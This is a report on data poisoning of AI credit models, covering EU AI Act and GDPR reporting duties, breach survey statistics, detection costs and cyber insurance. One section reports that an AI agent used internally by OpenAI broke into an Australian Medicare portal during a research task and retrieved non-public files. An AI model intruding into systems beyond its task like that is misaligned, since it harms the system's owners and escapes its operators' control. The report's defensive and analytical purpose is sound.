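The EU AI Act deals with poisoning directly, but the relevant duties mostly don't apply to lenders yet. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and tampering with pre-trained components. It doesn't itself require anyone to report an attack.

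Article 15 was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, is December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review.

*Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents. A provider is the organisation that develops the system or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and at most 15 days after it becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is ten days for a death and two days for some other cases, such as serious disruption of critical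 infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act may not yet apply to credit models. It has formally applied since August 2, 2026, because *Article 113* does not postpone it. But it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 113 does postpone the rules that classify credit models as high-risk. Article 73 also refers to systems "placed on the Union market", which may not describe a model that a lender built only for itself.

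Even when the duty applies, not every wrong decision is a serious incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists serious harm to health, property or the environment, and infringements of fundamental rights. Errors by Gold's model could qualify as discrimination because it misjudges a demographic group, but errors that mostly lose the lender money probably would not count as a serious incident.

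Article 73 also requires a provider to inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. A lender covered by the rule should therefore preserve the corrupted model and notify the authorities before attempting repairs.

| Rule | Can an alteration count if nobody copied data? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, notice to the regulator | Yes, if it affects personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible |
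| GDPR, notice to individuals | Yes, if the risk to them is likely to be high | Without undue delay |
| US state laws | Usually not where the law requires acquisition. Possibly where access is enough | Varies by state |
| SEC rule, as adopted in 2023 | Yes, if the incident is material | Four business days after deciding it is material |
| US bank regulators' rule, as adopted in 2021 | Yes, if it seriously disrupts the bank or is likely to | 36 hours after determining this |
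| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Yes, if it causes a serious incident | Normally at most 15 days after becoming aware. For credit models, possibly not before December 2027 |

### The lender's first notice

Suppose the lender has European customers. When its alarm sounds on day 144, the lender knows only that its error rate has probably risen, and has no evidence of an intruder.

The 72 hours probably don't start that day. Under the EDPB's guidelines, an organisation becomes "aware" when it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. It may investigate briefly first, and may not count as aware while it does so, but the investigation has to start as soon as possible. If the lender waits three months for a committee to review the alarm, a regulator could treat the delay as a failure to notify.

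So the lender should begin with whichever check can settle the legal question fastest. Comparing two saved copies of the repayment table, for example, might take only a day or two. Suppose that on day 147 staff find hundreds of defaulted loans changed to "repaid", and the database log shows that an unfamiliar account made the edits. The lender is now reasonably certain that a breach occurred, and has until day 150 to notify the regulator. It can't delay the notice until it has trained clean models or reviewed the individual loans.

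Without an earlier copy of the table, the starting point is harder to determine. A shift in one group's approvals is a reason to investigate but may not establish a breach. If staff then compare a sample of that group's records with bank statements and find false repayments that no employee can explain, the lender has much stronger grounds for certainty. It could also notify earlier as a precaution.

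The GDPR lets an organisation supply information in phases and give approximate numbers. The EDPB's draft template has an option for an incomplete notice, in which many answers can be "to be determined". The EDPB took comments on the draft until August 5, 2026 and planned to decide afterwards when national regulators would start using it. But the template is already a useful guide to what the lender could report by day 150:

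- The date of the breach can be an estimate from the database log, with an explanation of how the lender reached it.
- The date the lender became aware is day 147. The template doesn't allow this to be left open.
- The breach is an integrity breach through unauthorised data modification. Whether the intruder also copied data can be "to be determined".
- The lender can count the borrowers whose records changed. It doesn't yet know how many of the roughly 288,000 applications since the first corrupted decision had the wrong result.
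- The likely consequence is that the lender used modified data that was no longer valid.
- The measures so far are a return to an older model, a halt to retraining and human review of the suspect group.

The lender should not write that "no personal data was affected" just because it has found no sign of copying, since the edits themselves affected personal data. It should also not give 720, the estimated number of extra defaults, as the number of people affected.

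If the lender uses an outside company to run the model on its customers' data, the company must report a breach to the lender without undue delay. It doesn't have to assess the risk first. The EDPB considers the lender aware of the breach once the company has told it, so if the company is slow to report, customers can go uninformed for weeks before the lender's 72-hour deadline starts to run.

### The Australian Medicare portal

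An incident in Australia shows how much of a delay can come after a breach is discovered. In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public files. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent had been asked to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

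This was mainly a breach of confidentiality, and a limited one. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quotes the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, as saying that the files held aggregated statistics and that the agent had accessed no individual's medical data. The agent could also write to the server, where it created a small test file, but OpenAI reported no evidence that it had deleted data.

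| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent broke into the portal | No one, as far as the published record shows |
| By August 12 | A review of old training and test runs found the break-in | OpenAI's security team |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed a public address for security tips | No one in government yet |
| September 11 | Staff saw the email in a daily check | The cybersecurity team at Services Australia, which runs the portal |
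| September 15 | Services Australia confirmed the weakness and reported the email | The Australian Cyber Security Centre |
| About September 18 | Services Australia told its minister | Katy Gallagher |
| September 19 | Word reached the top of government | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator |
| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach | The public |

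In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Albanese dates the break-in to June 18, US time. Counting by Australian dates, he announced it 97 days later. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover what its agent had done and then at least 29 more to tell Services Australia. The Australian government took the remaining 14 days to announce the break-in. Better monitoring could have shortened only the time OpenAI took to discover it.

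OpenAI wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, and it apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). A first notice in August could have named the portal and the weakness and left the rest for later. By comparison, Anthropic took three days to notify the affected companies after it identified break-ins by its own models.

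Part of the delay after September 10 occurred because OpenAI sent its email to a public mailbox that Services Australia checked once a day. Nobody saw the message for almost 36 hours. Albanese called both the delay and the use of a public mailbox unacceptable.

A law like the GDPR would probably not have made OpenAI report sooner. Its 72-hour reporting duty falls on the organisation responsible for the personal data, which would have been Services Australia, and the agent apparently reached no personal data. OpenAI knew about the break-in because it was running the agent that broke in. Australia set up a taskforce to examine whether the breach was illegal and whether existing laws are adequate for AI. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

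## What industry breach surveys report about AI

Companies rarely publish what a breach cost them or when they first recognised it, so security managers and journalists get those figures from surveys. The best known is the annual Cost of a Data Breach report from IBM and the Ponemon Institute, a firm that researches privacy and information security. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) describes it as the report that security teams "quietly use to justify next year's budget".

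IBM's annual breach survey first covered AI in 2025 (IBM, 2025). Attacks on AI systems made up a larger share of breaches in the 2026 report than in the 2025 one. But neither the 2025 report nor IBM's public summaries of the 2026 report give a detection time for attacks on AI models, and the 2025 figure for data poisoning comes from about 12 organisations.

### How IBM and Ponemon build the survey

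Ponemon carries out the research, and IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes it. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Claims Journal's *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (2026) reports that Ponemon interviewed more than 3,550 of their managers, which is about six per organisation. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) explains the method in detail. The interviewees know about their organisation's breach and what it cost to resolve, and include chief executives, finance heads, IT staff and risk managers.

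The survey defines a breach as an event that potentially puts personal, financial, medical or confidential records at risk. Ponemon excludes very small and very large breaches. The breaches included in the 2026 edition ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 compromised records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). These criteria suit data theft better than data alteration. The false flood deadline in the insurer's retrieval store compromised no records, so it would not qualify, however many customers it misled. The lender's breach could qualify because the intruder copied its customer table, regardless of what happened to its model.

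Ponemon adds up the cost of each breach from the activities it led to, in four groups. The amounts are the 2025 averages.

- Detection and escalation ($1.47 million) covers investigations, audits, crisis management and reports to the board.
- Lost business ($1.38 million) covers downtime, lost customers and damage to reputation.
- Post-breach response ($1.20 million) covers help desks, credit monitoring, legal costs, discounts and fines.
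- Notification ($0.39 million) covers telling customers and regulators.

Interviewees mark each cost on a number line instead of giving an exact amount. IBM says this protects confidentiality and leads more organisations to take part. Interviewees estimate indirect costs separately, and the researchers extrapolate the value of lost customers. None of the four cost groups clearly includes losses from the corrupted decisions themselves, such as the lender's 720 extra defaults.

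### The 2025 and 2026 editions compared

The 2025 figures below come from IBM's full report. Most of the 2026 figures come from SecureWorld and from a law firm's summary, Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026).

| Measure | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations studied | 600 | 602 |
| Average cost of a breach | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
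| Mean time to identify a breach | 181 days | 183 days |
| Mean time to contain it | 60 days | 64 days |
| Breach lifecycle (the two times added) | 241 days | 247 days |
| Organisations reporting a breach of AI models or applications | 13% | 21% |
| Share of those that lacked proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% |
| Organisations reporting an incident with shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
| Average cost of a breach involving shadow AI | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |

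The survey covered only organisations that had had a breach, so the 21% is a share of those organisations and can't show how common such attacks are among companies in general. An IBM subheading gives the figure as "more than 20% of organizations", which a reader could easily take to mean a fifth of all companies.

The rise from 13% to 21% means an increase from about 78 organisations to about 126. Attackers may have become more interested in AI, but organisations may also have had more AI systems to attack or become better at recognising attacks. As far as the published figures show, the survey doesn't measure how many AI systems each organisation runs, so readers can't use it to tell these explanations apart.

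The finding that 92% of organisations with an AI breach lacked access controls is informative only if other organisations lacked them less often. According to Security Management, 40% of organisations in the 2026 survey used access controls on their AI models and data. If only 8% of those with an AI breach had them, about 48% of the others must have had them. This difference is large, but it may exaggerate the benefit of access controls, because managers whose AI system has just been attacked are likely to judge their earlier controls harshly.

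### Attacks on AI models and applications

The 2025 report breaks down AI incidents by type and by impact. Organisations could choose more than one answer. The last column converts each percentage into an approximate number of organisations out of 78.

| Answer in the 2025 survey | Share | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| **Type of incident** | | |
| Supply chain compromise (applications, plug-ins and other connected software) | 30% | 23 |
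| Model inversion | 24% | 19 |
| Model evasion | 21% | 16 |
| Prompt injection | 17% | 13 |
| Data poisoning | 15% | 12 |
| **Impact** | | |
| Operational disruption | 31% | 24 |
| Unauthorised access to sensitive data | 31% | 24 |
| Loss of data integrity | 29% | 23 |
| Financial loss | 23% | 18 |
| Reputational damage | 17% | 13 |

Adding up these types would not give the number of corrupted decisions, because some of the incidents were leaks. Model evasion doesn't belong in that number either, because the attacker crafts an input that the model gets wrong and doesn't alter the system.

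Loss of data integrity is the closest category to corrupted decisions. About twice as many organisations reported it as reported poisoning, so they must often have attributed the loss to something other than poisoning. But a reported loss might mean that an attacker scrambled some customer records without affecting any model's decisions.

The poisoning figure is imprecise because it comes from only 78 organisations. If they were a random sample, 12 cases would be compatible with a true share of about 9% to 25%. The sample isn't random, and IBM warns that margins of error can't be applied to its data, so the real uncertainty is larger.

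In 2026 the most common causes of AI breaches were compromised applications, plug-ins and connections between programs (27%) and badly configured cloud services (27%), according to IBM. These are ordinary security failures, but either could give an intruder write access to a system prompt or a training table.

#### What the attacks cost

In 2025, breaches that targeted an organisation's AI cost an average of $4.46 million, almost the same as the overall average of $4.44 million. In 2026, IBM reported much higher costs for two types of attack, model inversion ($6.07 million) and prompt injection ($5.89 million). Baker Donelson lists data poisoning among the other costly types but gives no amount. IBM calls inversion and prompt injection the most expensive types, so the average for poisoning was presumably no higher than $5.89 million.

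IBM's explanation, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive (2026), is that such attacks affect how a model reasons and responds, so repair extends "beyond technical recovery into trust and governance". This is plausible for prompt injection but explains less about model inversion, which extracts data from a model without changing its behavior.

The victims' locations could also explain the higher costs. American breaches cost an average of $10.22 million in 2025 and $11.5 million in 2026, far more than breaches elsewhere. In 2025, American organisations made up 11% of the sample but contributed about a quarter of the global average. Weighting each region's average cost by its share of the sample gives exactly the published figure of $4.44 million, so the global average depends on how many organisations Ponemon recruits in each country.

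If 11% of the organisations were again American in 2026, the others would have averaged about $4.2 million. If 17% of the 126 organisations with AI breaches reported prompt injection, as in 2025, that group had about 21 members, and two of them would normally be American. If five were American instead, the group's average would be about $5.9 million even if prompt injection added nothing to the cost of a breach.

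Ponemon tries to keep the whole sample comparable from year to year by recruiting organisations with similar industries, sizes and locations. It can't do this for a small group within the sample, because it doesn't choose which organisations will report a prompt injection.

An average can change a lot from year to year in a group of this size, as it did in healthcare. Hospitals and clinics made up 2% of the 2025 sample, or roughly 12 organisations, about the same number as reported data poisoning. Their average breach cost fell from $9.77 million in 2024 to $7.42 million in 2025 and $6.64 million in 2026, when the global average rose 12%. Yet healthcare breaches took longer in 2026, with a lifecycle of 292 days according to *2026 CODB Industry Deck Healthcare* (2026), up from 279. Hospitals may have found cheaper ways to respond, or the average may have fallen because Ponemon interviewed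 different organisations.

*IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026) gives another pair of 2026 averages: $5.33 million for incidents involving AI and $4.70 million for those without. The $5.33 million figure appears to update the 2025 figure of $4.46 million, but it may cover a broader group of incidents. If 21% of breaches cost $5.33 million and the other 79% cost $4.70 million, the overall average would be $4.83 million instead of $4.99 million. An average of $4.99 million would require about 46% of breaches to involve AI, which is close to the 43% of organisations that reported a shadow AI incident. Comparing $4.46 million with $5.33 million could therefore exaggerate the rise in the cost of attacks on AI models.

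### No published detection time for a corrupted model

The AI chapter of IBM's 2025 report gives the time to identify and contain breaches only for those involving shadow AI, meaning AI tools that employees use without approval. These breaches took 185 days to identify and 62 to contain, a total of 247 days, compared with 241 for all breaches. An employee can cause such a breach by pasting customer records into an unapproved chatbot, without anyone attacking a model.

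IBM's press release and articles about its 2026 survey give costs for attacks on models but no times. Summaries by two law firms, Baker Donelson and Alston & Bird (2026), give no times either.

The 2026 lifecycle for all breaches is 247 days, the same as the 2025 figure for shadow AI. Neither figure shows that "AI breaches take 247 days to detect", because neither measures AI breaches as a whole and both include the time to contain a breach.

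Digital Watch's *AI breaches push data leak costs to new heights despite global decline* makes another version of the claim, describing AI incidents in the 2025 survey as "harder to contain". That survey's AI chapter gives a containment time only for shadow AI, and that time is two days longer than average.

Supply chain attacks had a lifecycle of 258 days in 2026, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Global Data Breach Cost Rises 12% to Almost $5 Million* (2026). Many AI incidents also start in connected software, but the figure doesn't measure how long a lender's staff would take to notice a shift in its approvals, since most of these supply chain breaches presumably involved stolen data.

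Even a lifecycle for poisoned models would differ from a detection delay, because it would include containment and presumably any time a backdoor lay dormant. It would also leave out repairs that continued after containment. In 2025, 35% of the organisations said they had fully recovered from their breach, and 76% of those needed more than 100 days.

#### Mandiant's 14 days and Verizon's definition

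The median intrusion that Mandiant investigated in 2025 went unnoticed for 14 days, while IBM's mean time to identify a breach is 183 days. A few very long breaches can raise a mean without affecting a median, which explains some of the gap, but probably not most of it. In IBM's 2026 survey, breaches that took under 200 days to identify and contain cost an average of $4.32 million, and longer ones cost $5.65 million. The overall average was $4.99 million, which is what an even mix of the two would give, so about half of the breaches must have taken more than 200 days. Containment took only 64 days on average, so a typical breach in IBM's sample probably went unidentified for months.

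The gap doesn't seem to depend on who noticed the breach. Organisations found about half of the intrusions themselves in both data sets (52% in Mandiant's and 50% in IBM's 2025 survey), and IBM's average was still 172 days for breaches that organisations' own security teams found. Accidents don't explain the gap either, because the breaches in IBM's data that insiders' mistakes caused had a shorter lifecycle than average in 2025, at 213 days.

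The remaining explanations concern method. Mandiant's investigators examine the victim's systems, while Ponemon relies on what managers report in interviews. Mandiant also sees only organisations that hire an incident-response company, which may be those that discovered something urgent. A lender could cite either 14 or 183 days for ordinary intrusions from a respectable source, but neither figure measures how long a corrupted model goes unnoticed.

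Verizon's annual breach count doesn't show how many models were corrupted either, because under the definition in its 2025 report, altering a model is a breach only if data is also disclosed.

### The organisations missing from the sample

Ponemon can interview only organisations that know they had a breach. If a lender's model has approved the wrong people for two years and nobody has noticed, the lender isn't in the survey, or is in it only because of a different breach.

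Like the list of recorded cases, the survey therefore over-represents short delays, and interviewing more lenders would not correct this. If six of ten attacked lenders discovered the corruption after 60 days and four after 900, a survey taken one year after the attacks would report an average delay of 60 days, while the true average is 396.

Many organisations in the survey had little chance of noticing corruption. Among those with breaches involving an AI model in 2025, only 30% had robust checks on their training data and 32% regularly audited their models. Nearly half of the organisations with an AI incident said it came from an outside vendor's product, and customers usually can't inspect a vendor's training data. About 48 organisations, or 8% of all those breached, were unsure whether their breach had involved an AI incident, four times the number that reported poisoning.

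Organisations that do notice a problem may also misclassify it. *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* attributes 22% of breaches to IT failure and 23% to human error (Underhill, 2026). A team that blamed bad loan approvals on a software bug would either report an IT failure or not count the episode as a breach at all.

The overall average could instead be too long, because Ponemon excludes very small breaches, and a company that stops an intruder within a day probably loses few records. But IBM believes its sample leans toward organisations with more mature security programmes, which presumably find breaches sooner. The net effect on the 247-day average is unclear. The missing organisations are a more serious problem for corrupted models, because altering a model can leave every system running and every customer file in place.

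### Figures that people confuse

"AI-enabled" attacks, in which criminals use AI as a tool, cost an average of $6.04 million, compared with $5.03 million when attackers did not use AI, according to Joos. The $6.04 million figure does not measure the cost of attacks on AI systems. Alston & Bird correctly describes the extra $1 million as a comparison with other malicious attacks. Security Management, the magazine of ASIS, mistakenly reported $6 million as the average for all breaches and gave the previous year's figure as $4.99 million, when it was $4.44 million.

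The landing page for IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) lists the average cost of a model inversion attack as "6M", which matches the first figure when rounded. Unlike the first figure, this one concerns attacks on AI, but those attacks target the secrecy of a model's training data.

IBM's reported 56% rise in AI-enabled attacks may also compare shares of two different groups. Attackers used AI in 16% of breaches according to the 2025 report, and in one in four malicious breaches according to the 2026 press release. The 56% is the increase from 16 to 25. But only 55% of the 2026 breaches were malicious, according to Underhill, so a quarter of those is about 14% of all breaches. If the 16% was a share of all breaches, AI-enabled attacks became slightly less common in the sample. If IBM meant malicious breaches in both years and described the earlier figure loosely, the increase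 is real.

Two figures for the extra cost of shadow AI circulate from the 2025 edition:

- **$670,000** is the difference between organisations with high levels of shadow AI, whose breaches cost $4.74 million on average, and those with low levels or none, at $4.07 million. It describes how much unapproved AI an organisation's staff use, whether or not that AI had anything to do with the breach.
- **$200,000** is roughly the difference between breaches that involved a shadow AI incident, at $4.63 million, and the average for all breaches, at $4.44 million.

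PYMNTS's *IBM Finds Improper Controls in 97% of AI-Related Data Breaches* quotes a statement that high levels of shadow AI added $670,000 "to the global average breach cost". But breaches at organisations with high levels of shadow AI cost an average of only $300,000 more than the global average. These figures imply that about 55% of the organisations had high levels of shadow AI, although only 20% reported an incident involving it.

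Baker Donelson's comparison for 2026, "$5.39 million versus $4.63 million", gives the cost of shadow AI breaches in that year's edition and in the previous one. It is easy to misread as the cost with and without shadow AI. The 2026 figure is $400,000 above that year's overall average. None of these amounts measures the effect of a corrupted model.

According to the 2025 report's summary, AI incidents also led to "broad data compromise" in 60% of cases. No single impact listed in the survey has that figure, but unauthorised access to sensitive data (31%) and loss of data integrity (29%) add up to it. If IBM added them, it double-counted organisations that chose both answers. Digital Watch then described the 60% as "data leaks", although nearly half of that sum would be loss of integrity, meaning data that was altered or damaged.

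IBM also expresses the 2026 average as $1,100 an hour. Spreading $4.99 million over the whole 247-day lifecycle gives about $840 an hour, while spreading it over only the 183 days before identification gives a rate close to IBM's. Neither rate can be multiplied by the length of an undetected compromise to estimate its cost, because many costs, such as legal fees and customer letters, begin only after discovery.

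### Weaknesses in the cost method

IBM lists the method's limitations. Ponemon chose the organisations by judgement, not at random, and didn't test whether those that declined to take part had different costs. Interviewees may not have answered accurately, and extrapolating costs may introduce bias. The analysis also leaves out variables that might explain the results. IBM still calls the sample "representative", which is hard to establish without knowing how the organisations that declined differ from those that took part.

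Nobody can check the reported costs against a company's accounts or insurance claims either, because Ponemon promises confidentiality and doesn't record which organisation gave which figures. IBM says that anonymity and the number line encourage participation. That is a reasonable trade for a subject companies avoid discussing, but the results are still managers' estimates of what a breach cost.

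Some of those estimates are much more reliable than others. A company has an invoice for its forensic investigators, but it has to guess how many customers left because of the breach and how much they would have spent. Detection, escalation and lost business together made up 63% of the 2026 average, so a large part of the total depends on an estimate of sales the company didn't make.

IBM warns readers not to multiply its cost per record by millions of records, because the study includes no breaches of that size. Doing so can overstate the cost of a large breach, since some costs, such as hiring investigators, grow much more slowly than the number of records. For example, at the 2025 average of $160 per customer record, the 3.7 million chat transcripts in the exposed Sears databases would have cost $592 million, even if each transcript counted as only one record.

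IBM's 2026 survey associates extensive use of AI and automation in security with costs $1.93 million lower per breach and a breach lifecycle 65 days shorter. IBM sells security software and services, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. Organisations that use these tools extensively may also have larger security teams, better records or simpler systems. The survey compares averages and doesn't assign the tools at random, so it can't show how much of that difference a company would save by buying them.

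The same problem affects the link between how long a breach lasts and what it costs. In 2026, breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost $1.33 million more on average than shorter ones. SecureWorld calls the two groups the "same kind of breach" and attributes the difference almost entirely to speed. But a breach that spreads across five systems takes longer to investigate and costs more to repair than one confined to a single laptop, even if the company discovers both on the first day. Faster detection probably saves money, since an intruder has less time to do damage, but the survey doesn't show that finding a given breach sooner would save $1.33 million.

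## Estimating the cost of corrupted decisions

No survey average can tell the lender what its corrupted loans will cost, because that depends on how many bad loans it makes each day and how long it goes on making them. It can build an estimate from its own figures instead:

cost = response and repair + (corrupted decisions per day × loss per decision × days until stopped) + review, compensation and penalties.

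In the example, the lender's 20 corrupted approvals a day lead to five extra defaults. If each default costs $8,000 after recoveries, the decision losses (the part in brackets) grow by $40,000 a day, an average of $2,000 per corrupted approval. Multiplying all 20 approvals by $8,000 would overstate the loss fourfold, since most of these borrowers repay.

The estimate counts the days until the bad decisions stop, which may be well after the problem is discovered. If the lender left the model running during a three-week investigation, it would lose another $840,000.

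Much of the loss has yet to occur when the corruption is detected. The 720 extra defaults from 144 days of lending will cost $5.76 million, but a finance department that counted only the 270 or so that had already happened would report $2.16 million.

### Which costs the surveys count

The table completes the estimate for a lender that stops the model on day 144. The assumed costs are $600,000 for investigators, lawyers and a new model, and $40 for each of the 2,880 files that staff review.

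| Term | Lender's cost | Does IBM's survey count it? |
|---|---|---|
| Response and repair | $0.60 million | Mostly, under detection, notification and response. It doesn't list retraining a model |
| Decision losses | $5.76 million | Not clearly |
| Review of past decisions | $0.12 million | Probably, as assessment and audit |
| Compensation | $0.86 million | Partly, as legal costs and product discounts |
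| Penalties | None assumed | Yes, as regulatory fines |
| Total | $7.34 million | |

Decision losses make up nearly four fifths of the total. The total is higher than the average of $4.99 million per breach in the 2026 edition of IBM's survey, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because IBM's includes the cost of losing customers after a breach, which the lender would have to add to its own estimate.

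IBM counts only the expenses of the organisation that had the breach. It leaves out losses to customers and the public, which can be larger. If an insurer's AI assistant gives a customer the wrong deadline for a flood claim and the customer files too late, the customer loses the payout, but an estimate based on the insurer's accounts would show a gain. A public body, or any company that wants to know how much harm it has done, should estimate other people's losses separately.

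The compensation figure is based on the $20 million Michigan agreed to pay in the class settlement over MiDAS, its automated fraud system. Divided among the 20,000 or more people the state had wrongly accused, that comes to at most $1,000 each, though people would have received more if only some of them shared the money. The table applies $1,000 to each of the 864 borrowers who default, 30% of the 2,880 whose approvals were corrupted. Paying all 2,880 would cost $2.9 million, half as much as the decision losses, so compensation can matter even when each payment is small.

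A settlement is a poor measure of harm, however. Michigan had demanded $19,910 from one of the people it wrongly accused.

### What each check saves

The next table shows the estimated cost of each of the four detection delays from the earlier sections, using the simple formula. The two rows for monitoring by group assume that all five extra defaults fall in one group that receives 1% of the loans.

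| How the lender finds the problem | Days | Decision losses |
|---|---|---|
| All loan outcomes, overall rate | 144 | $5.8 million |
| Audit of 50 files a day, overall rate | 848 | $33.9 million |
| All loan outcomes, by group | 91.4 | $3.7 million |
| Audit of 50 files a day, by group | 22 | $0.9 million |

Monitoring outcomes by group cuts the time needed to collect evidence from 54 days to 1.4, which saves $2.1 million. Better statistics can save almost nothing more, because the lender still has to wait 90 days to learn whether a borrower defaults and loses $3.6 million while it waits. If it judged loans after 12 months, the wait alone would cost $14.6 million. The audit by group costs far less because auditors don't have to wait for a borrower to miss payments.

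The $33.9 million estimate should be treated with caution, because under the refined formula the same audit takes 145 days and the losses are $5.8 million. If a security manager used the higher figure to justify a budget, about $28 million of the claimed savings would come only from the choice of formula.

### Which assumption matters most

Doubling the loss per default doubles the decision losses, whichever check the lender uses. A larger corrupted share raises the daily loss but also makes the problem easier to detect, so its effect on decision losses is less obvious. The table shows decision losses at $8,000 per default when the lender monitors only its overall error rate.

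| Extra defaults a day | Daily loss | All outcomes, simple formula | Audit, simple formula | All outcomes, refined formula | Audit, refined formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $40,000 | $5.8 million | $33.9 million | $4.3 million | $5.8 million |
| 10 | $80,000 | $8.3 million | $17.4 million | $7.7 million | $4.8 million |
| 20 | $160,000 | $15.0 million | $9.1 million | $14.7 million | $3.5 million |
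| 50 | $400,000 | $36.4 million | $4.4 million | $36.0 million | $2.4 million |

A bigger attack costs the lender more if it relies on outcomes, because the wait is still 90 days, but less if it relies on the audit, because the auditors find the attack so much sooner.

The loss per default therefore has the most predictable effect, and the lender can find it in its own books. But the intruder chooses the corrupted share, so the lender doesn't know it in advance, and that share determines which check is better. Monitoring outcomes is cheaper under both formulas at five extra defaults a day, while the audit is cheaper at 20. A sensible estimate would include at least those two cases.

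Small daily losses can also add up. If the audit were the only check, an intruder who caused 1.4 extra defaults a day would go undetected for about 460 days and cost the lender about $5.2 million.

### What an extra audit is worth

Re-deciding 50 files a day at $40 each costs $730,000 a year. If the lender already monitors outcomes by group, adding the audit and analysing its results by group would reduce the decision losses from $3.7 million to $0.9 million per attack, saving about $2.8 million. The audit would pay for itself if such an attack happened at least once every four years or so.

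A smaller audit is better value. Reviewing 25 files a day would find the corruption in about 41 days and save $2.0 million per attack. It would cost $365,000 a year, so it would break even with one attack every five and a half years. Reviewing 100 files a day would find the corruption in about 12 days. Compared with reviewing 50, that would save only another $0.4 million per attack and cost another $730,000 a year, so the extra reviews would pay for themselves only if the lender suffered nearly two attacks a year.

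Nobody has published a reliable rate for attacks of this kind, so the lender has to judge whether one every four or five years is plausible. For many lenders it probably isn't, and the audit would then have to justify part of its cost by finding ordinary mistakes. The saving also disappears if the lender's groups don't match the intruder's target, because the lender would then notice a change this slight from the outcomes before the audit found it.

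The decision is easier for a lender that already audits 50 files a day for other reasons, because analysing the results by group takes little more than an analyst's time and could cut the audit's delay to 22 days.

### What insurance pays when data is altered

Cyber insurance would probably cover part of the cost of the lender's response but little or none of the $5.76 million in bad loans. Cyber policies commonly pay for investigating a breach, restoring data and replacing income lost while systems are down, but the lender's systems never went down.

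Tokio Marine HCC's specimen UK cyber policy (2026) counts unauthorised access to a computer system as a security breach whether or not the intruder copies anything. After such a breach, the policy covers forensic investigators, legal advice and notices to the people affected.

Cover for restoring the altered records is more doubtful. The policy pays to restore altered data only if a "system failure" caused the alteration, and it defines a system failure as an unplanned outage, interruption, failure, suspension or degradation of service. The lender could argue that a model approving the wrong people is a degraded service. But the altered records caused that degradation, and the policy requires the degradation to have caused the alteration.

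The same policy covers lost income only after a system failure. Its cover for transfer fraud applies when deception leads a company to pay an "unintended recipient", but the lender intended to pay the people it approved. The policy excludes investment, market and trading losses, so a trading firm with a corrupted model would have little chance of recovering them. It also excludes customers' claims about professional services, which might rule out a claim over bad advice from an AI assistant. None of its numbered exclusions mentions AI.

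Coverage for the policyholder's own costs depends on when an executive first discovers the event, so it can include hidden tampering that began before the policy did. But the insurer can refuse a claim if an executive reasonably should have known of the circumstances before a date set in the policy. A lender that left an alarm unexamined for months might have its claim refused for this reason. The policyholder also has to notify the insurer within 60 days of discovery.

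Other policies have different limits. The Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund's *Cyber Liability & Breach Response Endorsement* (2026), written for law firms, pays to restore data after a security breach without requiring an outage, as long as the firm regularly backed up the data. It doesn't pay for the value of the data, and it excludes trading losses and lost money except under its electronic crime cover. A UK policy from Zurich pays to replace corrupted digital assets but covers lost income only after an interruption of service. Under either policy, the lender would be more likely to recover the cost of correcting its repayment table than the cost of the loans.

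Business interruption insurance may need to mention retraining explicitly to cover it. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2025) advises companies to confirm that their insurance covers damaged training data and the cost of retraining corrupted models.

#### Policies that name AI

Some insurers now cover data poisoning explicitly. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, endorsements (additions to a policy) and exclusions. They found eight whose public descriptions appear to cover data poisoning, which made it one of the more widely covered threats. But they counted a threat as covered if a product page named it, and they call their totals an upper bound. Whether any of the eight would pay for bad loans as well as repairs depends on contract wording that is generally not public.

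The insurer AXA XL has sold one such endorsement since late 2024. The endorsement is for firms that develop their own AI applications, according to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*. The lender might qualify because it trains its own model, but a company that rents a chatbot might not. Carrier Management (2026) reports a similar warning that many new endorsements are narrow and serve AI developers more than AI users.

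The cyber insurer Coalition (2024), which is separate from the Coalition for Secure AI, announced an endorsement covering an "AI security event", in which AI technology causes a failure of computer security. That wording describes AI as the cause of a break-in, but in the lender's case a break-in compromised the AI. Coalition now includes AI-specific events in its basic definition of a security failure and says it made the change after hearing concerns about prompt injection.

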